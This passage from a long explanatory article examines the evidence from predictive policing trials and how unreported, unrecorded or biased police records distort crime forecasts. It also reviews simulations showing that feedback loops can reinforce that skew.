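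Here μ is the division's expected number of crimes without these patrols, and β is the change in that number for each extra minute of patrol. With the model's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes. At average patrol levels, that is about 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have 58, which is the 7.4% reduction the paper reports. With the analyst's map, every 1,000 minutes was associated with 0.47 fewer crimes, but this association was not statistically significant.

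The 7.4% therefore compares patrols with no patrols. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's online guide to what works in criminal justice, describes it as a significant improvement on patrols that used the analyst's map, but the paper reports no test of that difference. In a rough test using the published standard errors, 0.43 for the model and 0.51 for the analyst, the gap between the slopes is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67. A gap this large would be common even if both maps worked equally well.

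The researchers randomised the maps, but not how long officers patrolled the flagged cells. On days with many burglaries, officers have more calls to answer and less time for these patrols. Patrol time would then be lower when crime was higher, making β negative even if patrols deterred nobody.

Comparing the days directly avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the model's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. The published totals for Southwest leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so they are not comparable. Numbers this small could easily hide a difference of a few per cent, so the trial neither shows nor rules out a modest benefit from the software.

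Staff at the Shreveport police department built a forecasting model. Each month it estimated the chance of at least one property crime in every 400-foot-wide cell, and maps showed cells above 40% in orange and those above 60% in red. Three districts used these maps to direct overtime patrols, while three similar districts spent overtime on places where crimes had already clustered. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the trial in 2014. Compared with the same months a year earlier, property crime fell by about 40 incidents per district in the forecast group and 24 in the comparison group. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

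The trial was unlikely to detect an effect. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for a trial of this size to detect it reliably. The police also skipped the monthly planning meetings meant to keep tactics consistent, and overtime in the forecast districts dropped from about 1,200 hours a month to 400 after August. In the first four months, property crime fell by 35% in two forecast districts under one commander, compared with their matched districts. RAND warns against reading much into this, since property crime in the two groups had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years.

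Officers' reactions may be the most useful evidence from Shreveport. The flagged cells barely changed from month to month, and some officers said when they saw a new map that they already knew where the hot spots were. They valued the time to talk to residents and follow up crimes more than the maps.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested ways for police to respond to crime forecasts. The HunchLab software flagged three cells, each 500 feet wide, in every district for one eight-hour shift a day. Five districts only told officers about the cells at roll call. Five also assigned a marked car to them, five assigned an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers, and five policed as usual without access to the software. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the companies that had owned HunchLab, although several worked for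 the police department.

In the districts with marked cars, property crime in and around the flagged cells was 31% lower than in the ordinary districts. The 95% interval runs from 73% lower to 78% higher. The paper reports a two-tailed p-value of 0.208, but this interval implies about 0.4. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made no noticeable difference to property crime. That pattern would make sense if patrols reduce crime by being seen, but the data are too limited to establish it.

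Crime counts were very low because the cells were so small and the shifts so short. Over the property phase, the five ordinary districts had only 68 property crimes in and around their flagged cells, so a 31% cut would be about 21 crimes in three months. Violent crime was rarer still. Recorded violent crime was higher in both the districts with roll-call briefings and those with marked cars than in the ordinary districts, though not significantly. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* concludes that, on balance, the experiment did not have its intended effects.

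The researchers had also set two rules that probably made HunchLab perform worse. The software had to choose three cells in every district, including quiet ones, and to vary its choices a little because officers in another city had found repeat visits boring.

The Pittsburgh trial has the strongest result. Each week, Fitzpatrick and colleagues forecast chronic hot spots, where violence is high all year, and temporary ones, where it flares up for a short time. Areas took turns receiving extra patrols (a crossover design), so each served as its own comparison. Over 12 months, serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in hot spots with extra patrols, or 24 fewer crimes than the roughly 95 expected without them.

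Neighbouring cells also seemed to benefit slightly. The researchers did not randomise how much patrol each hot spot received or whether officers came on foot or by car, so any comparison between foot and car patrols is open to the same doubt as the patrol minutes in Los Angeles. A total of 24 crimes is also a small base for a precise percentage, and the trial had no group patrolling hot spots picked by an analyst.

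### Hot spots policing without the software

There is far more evidence on hot spots policing in general, most of it from places that researchers or police picked by counting past crimes. Across 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, 62 of 78 tests showed noteworthy falls in crime or disorder. The average benefit across the pooled results is small but statistically significant, and it is smaller in the randomised studies. Published studies may also overstate the benefit somewhat, because studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published.

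Some of these programmes used far more officers than the forecasting trials. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, which Mohler and colleagues describe, officers patrolled 60 hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and crime was 23% lower than in similar places without the patrols. In the Los Angeles trial, officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each flagged cell. The trial's small effects may be due as much to the short patrol time as to the quality of the forecast.

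Most studies that counted crimes in the streets surrounding patrolled places found that crime also fell in those streets, possibly because offenders don't know exactly where the patrols stop. This is evidence against the standard objection that patrols only move crime around the corner, an effect criminologists call displacement.

In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets in Bogotá to eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services, both or neither. Security improved on the treated streets, but worse security on other streets outweighed the gain.

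The scale of the Bogotá experiment may help to explain the difference, because an experiment needs many streets to detect a small rise in crime on each one. If patrols prevent one crime on each of 10 streets, but 100 nearby streets gain an average of 0.15 crimes each, the patrols have prevented 10 crimes and moved or caused 15.

Displacement can also make patrols look more effective in a trial than they are. If one crime moves from a patrolled street to a comparison street, the gap between them widens by two while the city's total stays the same. The Los Angeles trial avoided this problem within each division by counting all the crime there, but a patrol could still have affected crime the next day, when officers might have had the other map.

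### When patrols change the records

All four trials measured crime with police records, and extra patrols can change the records as well as the crime. In the earlier notation, recorded burglaries are A × r × c, and a patrol may alter any of the three. Suppose a district has 100 thefts and victims report half of them. Patrols prevent 10 thefts, but residents who now see officers every day begin to report 55% of the rest. If the police record every report, the total goes from 50 to 49.5, so a 10% fall in thefts looks like a 1% fall. This may have happened in Shreveport, where officers said that residents had become more willing to give them information. The error can also go the other way, because officers under pressure to show results may record fewer of the reports they receive, which lowers the total even if crime hasn't changed.

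Discovered incidents are an even worse measure. If 1,000 people carry cannabis and officers find 2% of them, the police record 20 offences. If patrols then deter 200 of the carriers but find 4% of the rest, the police record 32. Recorded drug crime rises by 60% even though actual drug crime has fallen by 20%. A drop in burglary, car theft or robbery is therefore better evidence of the patrols' effect than any change in recorded drug offences, and the trials sensibly concentrated on crimes that victims report.

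Even for those crimes, a fall in the flagged cells means little without a comparison group. Cells are flagged partly because they have had an unusually bad spell, and most bad spells end by themselves. Suppose a police force flags 100 cells that steadily average two burglaries a month each but happened to have four last month. Next month they will have about two each again, and a commander who sent patrols there could report that burglary had halved. A randomised trial allows for this effect, called regression to the mean, because the comparison cells were having the same kind of bad spell.

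## How far do police records depart from the crime that happened?

The earlier formulas for reported and discovered incidents combine into one for R, the expected number of records:

R = A × r × c + D

As before, A is actual incidents, r the reporting rate and c the share of reports that police record. D is the number of discovered incidents. Very different places can produce the same R:

| Actual incidents | Victims report | Police record | Officers discover | Records |
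|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 100% of reports | 0 | 60 |
| 75 | 80% | 100% of reports | 0 | 60 |
| 150 | 50% | 80% of reports | 0 | 60 |
| 80 | 50% | 100% of reports | 20 | 60 |

An analyst who has only the 60 records cannot tell these places apart.

Suppose burglars break into 100 homes in one district, Hilltop, and 150 in another of the same size, Riverside. Hilltop's residents report 60% of the burglaries, Riverside's report 30%, and police record every report. The map shows 60 burglaries in Hilltop and 45 in Riverside, so the safer district appears to have more burglary, and a forecast fitted to these records would rank the districts the same way. If residents of both districts reported 40%, the map would show 40 and 60, which understates the burglaries but ranks the districts correctly. Low reporting therefore does little harm to a hot-spot map if it is equally low everywhere.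 Because Riverside has 1.5 times as many burglaries, the order flips once Hilltop's reporting rate is more than 1.5 times Riverside's.

### How many victims call the police

Victim surveys estimate r. Interviewers ask a random sample of people about recent crimes against them and whether the police found out. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give these results from the US National Crime Victimization Survey:

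| Offence | Police knew, 2023 | Police knew, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault (with a weapon or serious injury) | 57% | 69% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Police records capture a larger share of some offences than of others, which distorts any map that adds offences together. At the 2024 rates, a street with 100 car thefts gets 75 dots and a street with 100 other thefts gets 25, so the first appears to have three times as much crime.

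The share of property crime that victims report to the police is fairly steady, but the share of serious violence is not. It rose from about half to over 60% in 2024, and victims of robbery are unlikely to have changed their habits so much in a year. Only half of the usual sample, 109,341 people, answered the established questionnaire that year, because the other half tried out a new one. Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for the rise. Many people also decline to take part. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, puts the 2024 response rate at about 49% and points out that the published margins of error do not allow for differences between people who answered and people who refused.

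Results from the new questionnaire suggest that even the steady reporting rates are too high. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that for 2024 the new questionnaire found 104.6 "other thefts" per 1,000 households, where the old one found 79.3, and 3.2 rapes and sexual assaults per 1,000 people, where the old one found 2.0. Both found 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of* (Asher, 2026) notes that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims often leave unreported, although the rate for car theft, which they usually report, was also higher on the new questionnaire, at 8.9 rather than 6.3. If the police knew about none of the extra thefts, the true reporting rate for other theft was about 19%, not 25%. The bureau has used only the new questionnaire since January 2025,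 and its preliminary figures for that year do not include reporting rates, so those for 2024 are the latest.

### Who calls, and who doesn't

Poor people and ethnic minorities often have worse experiences of the police, but in the American survey they did not consistently report a smaller share of violent crime. Black victims reported 56% of it in 2023 and 51% in 2024, while white victims reported 42% and 48%. Asian victims reported less than either group in both years, at 29% and 40%. Reporting did not vary consistently with income. The poorest households reported the largest share in 2024, at 56%, but in 2023 they reported 39%, which was below average.

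Part of the explanation is that some groups suffer more serious crimes, which victims report more often. Victims reported 60% of serious violence (rape, robbery and aggravated assault) and 40% of simple assaults in 2024. Those two rates and each group's mix of crimes give an expected reporting rate for the group, which can be set beside the real one:

| Victims, 2024 | Serious share of their violent crimes | Expected reporting rate | Actual reporting rate |
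|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $25,000 | 61% | 52% | 56% |
| $25,000 to $49,999 | 29% | 46% | 43% |
| $200,000 or more | 36% | 48% | 49% |
| Black | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| White | 39% | 48% | 48% |

The mix of crimes accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the poorest and richest households, and for most of the small gap between Black and white victims. The remainder is well within the survey's year-to-year variation.

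The difference in reporting between age groups is much steadier. Victims aged 12 to 17 reported 23% of the violent crimes against them to police in 2023 and 22% in 2024, while those aged 65 or older reported 58% in both years. A map of recorded assaults therefore probably understates violence in places where most victims are teenagers.

Evidence on trust is more indirect. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites a national opinion survey suggesting that groups with a less favourable view of their local police are less likely to report crimes they witness. It also cites a 2011 US Justice Department finding that the Maricopa County Sheriff's Office in Arizona had built a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward. These findings can hold even though Black victims report as much as white victims nationally, because witnesses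 have less reason to call than victims and a national average can hide a county where fewer people call.

Correcting a crime map for unreported crime requires reporting rates for each neighbourhood, which a national survey cannot supply. The 2024 half-sample covered 69,396 households, fewer than one per census tract in the United States. Analysts can apply the national rate for an age or income group to an area where many of its members live, but this assumes, for example, that teenagers are equally likely to call the police in every district.

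### Small maps suffer most

In *The accuracy of crime statistics*, Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton (2022) used a simulation to study how under-reporting affects crime maps. They created a population with the census characteristics of Manchester, then used patterns from the Crime Survey for England and Wales to simulate which residents became victims and which crimes reached the police. They compared all the simulated crimes with those known to the police, in areas of several sizes. The proportion of crimes missing from police records varied much more between small areas than between large ones, so the police map understated some small areas' share of crime and overstated that of others.

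Some of the gap between police records and actual crime is due to chance. If 12 crimes happen on one street and 8 on another, and each victim has a 40% chance of reporting, the street with fewer crimes will have more records about 17% of the time, and the two will tie another 14% of the time. With 1,200 and 800 crimes, the order would almost never reverse. A large district also mixes people who tend to report with people who tend not to, while a single block may house mostly one or the other.

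Crime varies so much from block to block that police want maps of small areas, but under-reporting distorts these maps most. Maps of larger areas can also be wrong. In Hilltop and Riverside, reporting differs across whole districts, so adding up the streets still gives the wrong ranking. The simulation could include only the differences in reporting that the survey captured. If residents of one estate have stopped calling the police for reasons that their age and income do not predict, the real distortion is larger than the simulated one.

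### From report to record

Inspectors measure the share of reported crimes that police record by checking calls and incident logs against the crime database. They decide which reports should have been recorded as crimes under the counting rules, then look for the matching records. In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales did this for every force and estimated that 19% of reported crimes, more than 800,000 a year, were never recorded. The figure was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. If half the victims of violence call the police and the police record two-thirds of those reports, one violent crime in three appears on a crime map.

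Later inspections found that forces recorded more than 90% of reported crimes. This improvement makes old and new maps hard to compare. A force that went from recording 67% of violence reports to 90% would show a 34% rise in recorded violence even if the amount of violence stayed the same.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* focuses on counts by offence and over time, because national statistics mostly consist of these. A hot-spot map also depends on whether officers record crime equally carefully in every neighbourhood, and a national audit sample has too few records from each neighbourhood to show that.

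The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) describes a different check, which uses the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Interviewers ask victims whether they told the police, and statisticians scale the answers up to the whole population. They then compare the total with the crimes that police recorded, for offences that both sources cover. If victims reported an estimated 400,000 crimes and the police recorded 320,000, then c is about 80%. Unlike an audit of logs, this method can catch reports that nobody wrote down. However, it has all the weaknesses of the survey, and the ONS, the national statistics office that publishes the results, warns that the survey covers only people who live permanently in households.

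Victim surveys and police records can disagree about whether crime is rising. The Council on Criminal Justice's *When Crime Statistics Diverge* reports that the American survey showed violence up 75% between 2021 and 2022, while the police figures first published by the FBI showed a fall. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (2026) leaves simple assault out of the survey figures to bring the two definitions closer, but the police totals still include homicide, which the survey can't count because it relies on interviewing victims.

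Changes in recording rules can suddenly create hot spots. The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026) reports that robberies of businesses had the largest increase in the latest figures, after police received new instructions on recording theft and violence in shops. *Lawless Britain* (Nelson, 2026) puts the increase at 67% and attributes most of it to a change in April 2025 that made violent shop theft count as robbery. Nelson contrasts this with the survey, where robberies fell from 65,000 to 54,000 in a year. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the survey interviews households and not shops. On a crime map, the rule change matters most on shopping streets, where a cluster of robberies may appear even though shoplifters are behaving as before.

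Police maps also leave out most white-collar crime, which few forces look for, so a map of a financial district mostly shows crimes such as phone theft. Richardson and colleagues cite estimates that white-collar crime has affected about 25% of households and 49% of businesses, while about 7% of people experience property crime and 1% violent crime. The surveys behind these numbers may cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

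### When officers make the bad records

Some records are wrong because police officers broke the rules. Richardson and colleagues use the term "dirty data" for records that come from corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including false arrests and doctored statistics. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers told researchers that pressure to cut crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures, and commanders reportedly visited crime scenes to talk victims out of making complaints. Other officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Talking victims out of complaints lowers c and removes real crimes from the map, while planting drugs adds false ones to D.

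Mislabelled records can do as much damage as missing ones. Between 2005 and 2012, the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences, which hid a 7% rise in violent crime. Journalists exposed this in 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence on whether the mislabelled assaults went into PredPol's software.

They then looked for American police forces that had developed or used prediction software while under official investigation or court supervision for misconduct. They found 13, and in nine of these, records from the period of misconduct were available to the software. They describe three cases in detail, and the evidence for a link varies widely among them.

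Chicago has the most direct link between flawed police records and prediction software, although the software there scored people, not places. The police department's Strategic Subject List estimated each person's risk of involvement in a shooting, mostly from arrest records, such as earlier arrests for drugs, weapons or violence. The Justice Department found that Chicago officers had used unconstitutional force, mostly against Black and Latino residents, and that inaccurate police reports had sometimes led to false arrests. Records from that period fed the list, but how much they changed the scores can only be inferred. Richardson and colleagues point out that 56% of the city's Black men under 30 had a score, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the scores were wrong.

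In New Orleans, the Justice Department found unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and a racial gap in youth arrests too large to "plausibly be attributed entirely to the underlying rates" of offending. From 2012 the city used software from the data-mining company Palantir, which drew on police reports, calls and the cards officers filled in after stopping people. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data. They infer that bad records affected the results, because the software identified mostly young Black men as victims and perpetrators of violence, the same group that officers had targeted. They concede that there may be other explanations, and this overlap is weak evidence by itself because real differences in violence between groups would also produce it.

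The evidence that biased police records affected forecasts is weakest for Maricopa County. A federal court found in 2013 that sheriff's deputies had stopped and detained Latino drivers unconstitutionally, and later reviews found that the bias persisted in the office's data. But there is no evidence that the sheriff used forecasting software. The city of Mesa, inside the county, bought PredPol in 2016 and had access to a regional system for sharing police data, but Richardson and colleagues say they have no evidence that the sheriff's records entered PredPol. The company also said that it excluded traffic citations and drug offences, so the unlawful stops would probably not have reached the forecasts directly. The distrust that the Justice Department described may have had more effect, because fewer calls from Latino neighbourhoods would make them look safer than they were, even with traffic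 data excluded.

The study shows that several police forces were keeping unreliable records while they built or bought forecasting tools. It does not measure how much those records affected any forecast, and the secrecy around these contracts would have made that very difficult.

### Looking for distortion without knowing the truth

Analysts cannot observe actual crime, but they can look for inconsistencies in the records. Police learn of about three-quarters of car thefts but only a quarter of other thefts, so an area with plenty of recorded car theft and almost no other theft may have a reporting problem, or it may have a lot of unguarded parking. A sudden jump in one offence across a whole force is easier to interpret if it comes in the month when the counting rules changed, because the new rules probably caused it. Records from outside the police, such as hospital admissions for assault,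 also help, though injured people may live and seek treatment far from where they were attacked.

Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, automated this kind of check for Mexico City. They used 1.86 million crime records from prosecutors, dating from 2016 to January 2025, and sorted them into 1,058 hexagonal cells of about 0.7 square kilometres. The method has four steps:

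1. For each cell, the software calculates how the recorded crimes divide between hours of the day, days of the week and types of offence, along with features such as how long victims took to report.
2. A neural network turns these patterns into a short list of numbers, so that cells with similar patterns get similar lists.
3. The software finds the 32 cells most similar to each cell and averages their profiles, giving more weight to the closest matches.
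4. It scores how far the cell's own profile departs from that average. Each profile p is a list of 76 numbers scaled to length 1, and the score, called Neighbor Profile Divergence, is 1 − p · p̄, where p̄ is the average.

The software matches cells using only crime records, with no data on land use, income or population, so two "similar" cells may be a market and a housing estate that happen to have crimes at the same hours. Only 7% of the matched cells were close neighbours on the map.

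The researchers flagged the 53 cells with the top 5% of scores, many of them on the southern edge of the city. The five highest-scoring cells each had between 44% and 80% as many crimes as their matches. Varying the number of matches from 10 to 45 barely changed the ranking, and 45 of the 53 cells stayed in the top 5% throughout.

Despite that stability, the top cells may stand out only because they have few records. The five top cells had between 32 and 45 records each over about nine years, while the average cell had about 1,760. If 33 crimes were equally likely to fall in any hour of the day, about six of the 24 hours would be empty by chance, so a profile built from so few records will look odd beside an average of 32 cells. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues argue that the score does not simply pick out low counts, because it uses proportions, but proportions from small counts are noisy.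 They could test whether this noise explains the result by redrawing each cell's records at random and checking whether the same cells come out on top. They also dropped every cell with fewer than 30 records, and those cells may include places where people have given up reporting crime altogether.

The score also misses the simplest form of under-reporting. If residents of a cell report crimes of every type, at every hour, half as often as people elsewhere, their profile keeps the same shape and the score does not change. Comparing counts would show a shortfall, but a cell with half as many people would show one too. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting problem common to all the matched cells would also go unnoticed. They state that an unusual profile does not prove under-reporting, since land use, policing or administrative boundaries could cause it, and they present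 the scores as a way to choose where to investigate. They plan to check the method against victim surveys next.

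## When does a prediction reinforce the bias in its own data?

A forecast fitted to skewed records sends officers to the wrong places. There they record offences they would otherwise have missed, and those records feed the next forecast, which can increase the skew. Researchers have studied this feedback loop mostly through simulations, because nobody can observe the true level of crime. The loop's strength depends mainly on how many of a force's records come from its own patrols.

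### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with a map of drug use that did not come from the police. To make the map, they used a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real ones. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a US government survey, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

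Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. But the estimated drug users lived all over Oakland, roughly in proportion to population.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published self-exciting model on the drug records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it flagged. Patrols that followed the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in these groups. According to the American Mathematical Society, it was slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%.

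That first simulation had no feedback, and the model reproduced the pattern in the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the forecast sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates in flagged and unflagged squares then widened over the year. They conclude that the software "is predicting future policing, not future crime", which is a fair description for drug possession but less so for burglary.

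Nobody had measured the 20%. The map of drug use also looks even partly because it relies on national survey rates, which cannot pick out a neighbourhood where use is unusually heavy for local reasons. The map places drug users at home, too. Lum defends this in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Much of the other 35% was presumably dealing, which may well concentrate on a few streets. Some of the 200-fold gap is therefore probably real, although it is hard to believe that all of it is.

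### Two areas and one officer

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the loop mathematically for one officer and two areas, A and B. In their model, an urn holds one ball for each past record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

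Suppose that a visit to A turns up a crime with probability 0.6, and a visit to B with probability 0.5. Let p be A's share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes to A. On an average day A gains 0.6p records and B gains 0.5(1 − p), so A's share of the new records is

$$\frac{0.6p}{0.6p+0.5(1-p)}$$

If p, A's share of existing records, is 50%, A gets 54.5% of the new ones. That raises p, which raises A's share of the next records. For any p between 0 and 100%, A's share of new records is higher than p, so p tends towards 100%. Patrols in proportion to crime would make only 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%, of their visits to A. Ensign and colleagues show that any difference in crime rates has this effect, even 10% versus 11%.

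The result concerns the very long run. In the plain urn, if both areas start with 10 records, A's share on the average path does not reach 90% until the urn holds about 5.9 million. Discarding old records, as forecasting software usually does, speeds this up a great deal. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The urn then settles at fewer than 60 balls, so each new ball changes A's share more, and the average path takes about three and a half years to go from 50% to 90%.

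When the two areas have the same discovery rate, A's share of new records equals its share of old ones, and nothing pulls the patrols towards an even split. A's long-run share is then a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and whose shape here depends only on the starting records. The two districts in the earlier example had 1,000 cannabis carriers each but 10 and 40 recorded offences. If the urn starts with those records, the second district ends up with 80% of patrols on average, and almost always with between two-thirds and nine-tenths. The starting skew does not grow on average, but nobody could tell from the data that the districts are alike.

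When the data include only incidents that patrols discover, patrols become fixed on one area sooner if a force sends them all to the top-ranked areas than if it chooses areas at random. With two areas, the one with more records at the start gets every visit, and the other can never produce a new record, even if it has more crime.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with Lum and Isaac's data for Oakland. The two areas with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 incidents, and estimated drug use of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Patrols in proportion to estimated use would put 56.7% of officers in the first area. In 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days each, that area's share of officers converged to 100%.

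### Throwing away some of the discoveries

The urn goes wrong because a place that officers visit more often produces more records for the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some discoveries at random. When the officer discovers a crime in A, the software keeps it with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, 1 − p. It keeps a discovery in B with probability p. On an average day the data then gain

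- 0.6 × p × (1 − p) records from A, and
- 0.5 × (1 − p) × p records from B.

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both, so it cancels out of A's share of new records, which is 0.6/1.1 for any value of p:

| Patrols in A | A's share of new records | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 70% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 54.5% |

When survey statisticians sample some groups more heavily than others, they similarly give less weight to each answer from those groups.

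The correction changes only the records that go into the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years of patrols in Oakland. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied wildly from run to run. With it, the share fluctuated around the right value, though still with a lot of noise. The correction adds to the noise by discarding data. If 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 90% of what those patrols discover.

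The correction also assumes that the crime found per visit is proportional to the amount of crime in the area. If officers search twice as many people per visit in A as in B, the corrected share of patrols sent to each area settles at a level that reflects this difference in searching.

### What victims' reports change

Victims phone the police whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports add records for both areas every day. Ensign and colleagues included this by giving reported and discovered incidents a weight each in the data. With the same rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and with reports that match actual crime exactly, patrols settle at these shares:

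| Weight on reported incidents | Patrols in A in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 54.5% |

Even a small weight on reports keeps A from getting all the patrols. But Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the allocation is still wrong unless discovered incidents are given no weight or are corrected for. With equal weights, the error is only about two percentage points here, but it reaches seven if the rates are 0.9 and 0.3, when A's share of patrols settles at 82% instead of 75%.

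Across all crime, reports greatly outnumber discoveries. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024) cites figures showing that around 80% of reported crimes come from victims and witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. If 6% of records were discoveries, patrols in the example would settle within half a percentage point of the right share. Drug possession is near the other end of the table.

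### The developers' reply

PredPol said that its forecasts used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company's MacDonald said that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Azavea, which created HunchLab, likewise said that its models dealt with property and violent crime and used victims' reports. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not involve any of PredPol's actual predictions.

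Developers also object that the simulations assume patrols find more crime, when the purpose of hot spots policing is to deter it. The Pittsburgh trial supports them. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that officers made about 20,000 patrols of hot spots in the trial and only four arrests. Officers can record an offence without arresting anyone, but this rate is still far below the urn model's one discovery every two visits.

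In its answers to critics, HRDAG responds to the first objection in two ways. Lum says that the Oakland data held all recorded drug incidents, including those that did not lead to an arrest, and so resembled the type of data PredPol used. That answer is weak because officers may still have come across the incidents without arrests themselves. The better answer is that reports are also skewed if residents of some areas call the police less often. The developers' choice of data largely prevents a runaway loop, but it does not correct for unequal reporting.

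### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested the effect of unequal reporting by itself. They used a survey of about 10,000 people by Bogotá's chamber of commerce. For each of 19 districts, it gives the share of residents who were victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and the share of victims who told the police. Across districts, victimisation ranged from 5% to 18%, and reporting from 13% to 33%.

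The simulation had these steps:

1. Generate six years of crimes with a self-exciting model, in numbers that match each district's population and victimisation rate.
2. Delete crimes at random in each district until the share left equals its reporting rate.
3. Fit one forecasting model to all the crimes and another to the reported ones.
4. On each of 189 days, flag the 50 cells with the highest forecast, out of a grid of one-kilometre cells. These cover about 5.7% of the city.
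5. Repeat everything 50 times and compare the two sets of flagged cells with the true top 50.

The model fitted to all crimes flagged about the right number of cells in every district. The model fitted to reported crimes moved hot spots out of districts where few victims call the police. In Usaquén, which had the highest victimisation rate and the lowest reporting rate, it flagged on average 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it flagged 126.1% of the true number, or about 3.3 cells too many.

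The reporting rates reverse the order of the two districts, as they did for Hilltop and Riverside. Residents of Usaquén were about 40% more likely to be victims than residents of Kennedy (18 versus 13 per 100), but only 13% of victims in Usaquén reported the crime, compared with 28% in Kennedy. Usaquén therefore had 2.3 reporting victims per 100 residents, while Kennedy had 3.6.

Akpinar and colleagues also measured how much crime a cell needed before the model flagged it. The average threshold was 0.27 expected crimes a day in Kennedy and 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where only 15% of victims reported. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime to be flagged. A moving average of each cell's past crimes produced similar errors, so the choice of model made little difference.

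Dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate brought the number of flagged cells in most districts close to the true number, but the flagged cells were often the wrong ones. This correction raises every forecast in a district by the same factor, so it cannot restore crimes that happened to go unreported in one cell but not in the next. Chance may have had a larger effect than it would in practice, because the simulated city had a fortieth of Bogotá's population to save computing time.

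This simulation has no patrols, so the error stays the same size. It would last as long as the difference in reporting. The error could grow if residents who saw fewer officers became less willing to call the police.

### Is the model or the data at fault?

Lum and Isaac attribute the feedback loop to the data, and write that their broad conclusions apply to any algorithm that learns from unadjusted police records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can create a loop even when the data have no bias. They point out that the self-exciting model has the "boost" theory of crime built into it.

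In one test, forecasting software ran on a grid of 1,600 cells where crimes fell completely at random. Police recorded about 30% of crimes in an ordinary cell and more in cells with a high forecast, up to a maximum. The software refitted its model every day. A few cells had more crimes than usual by chance, officers went there because of the forecast, and their records kept the forecast high. This loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the cells had separated into a group with many records and a group with few, although the actual crime rate was the same everywhere.

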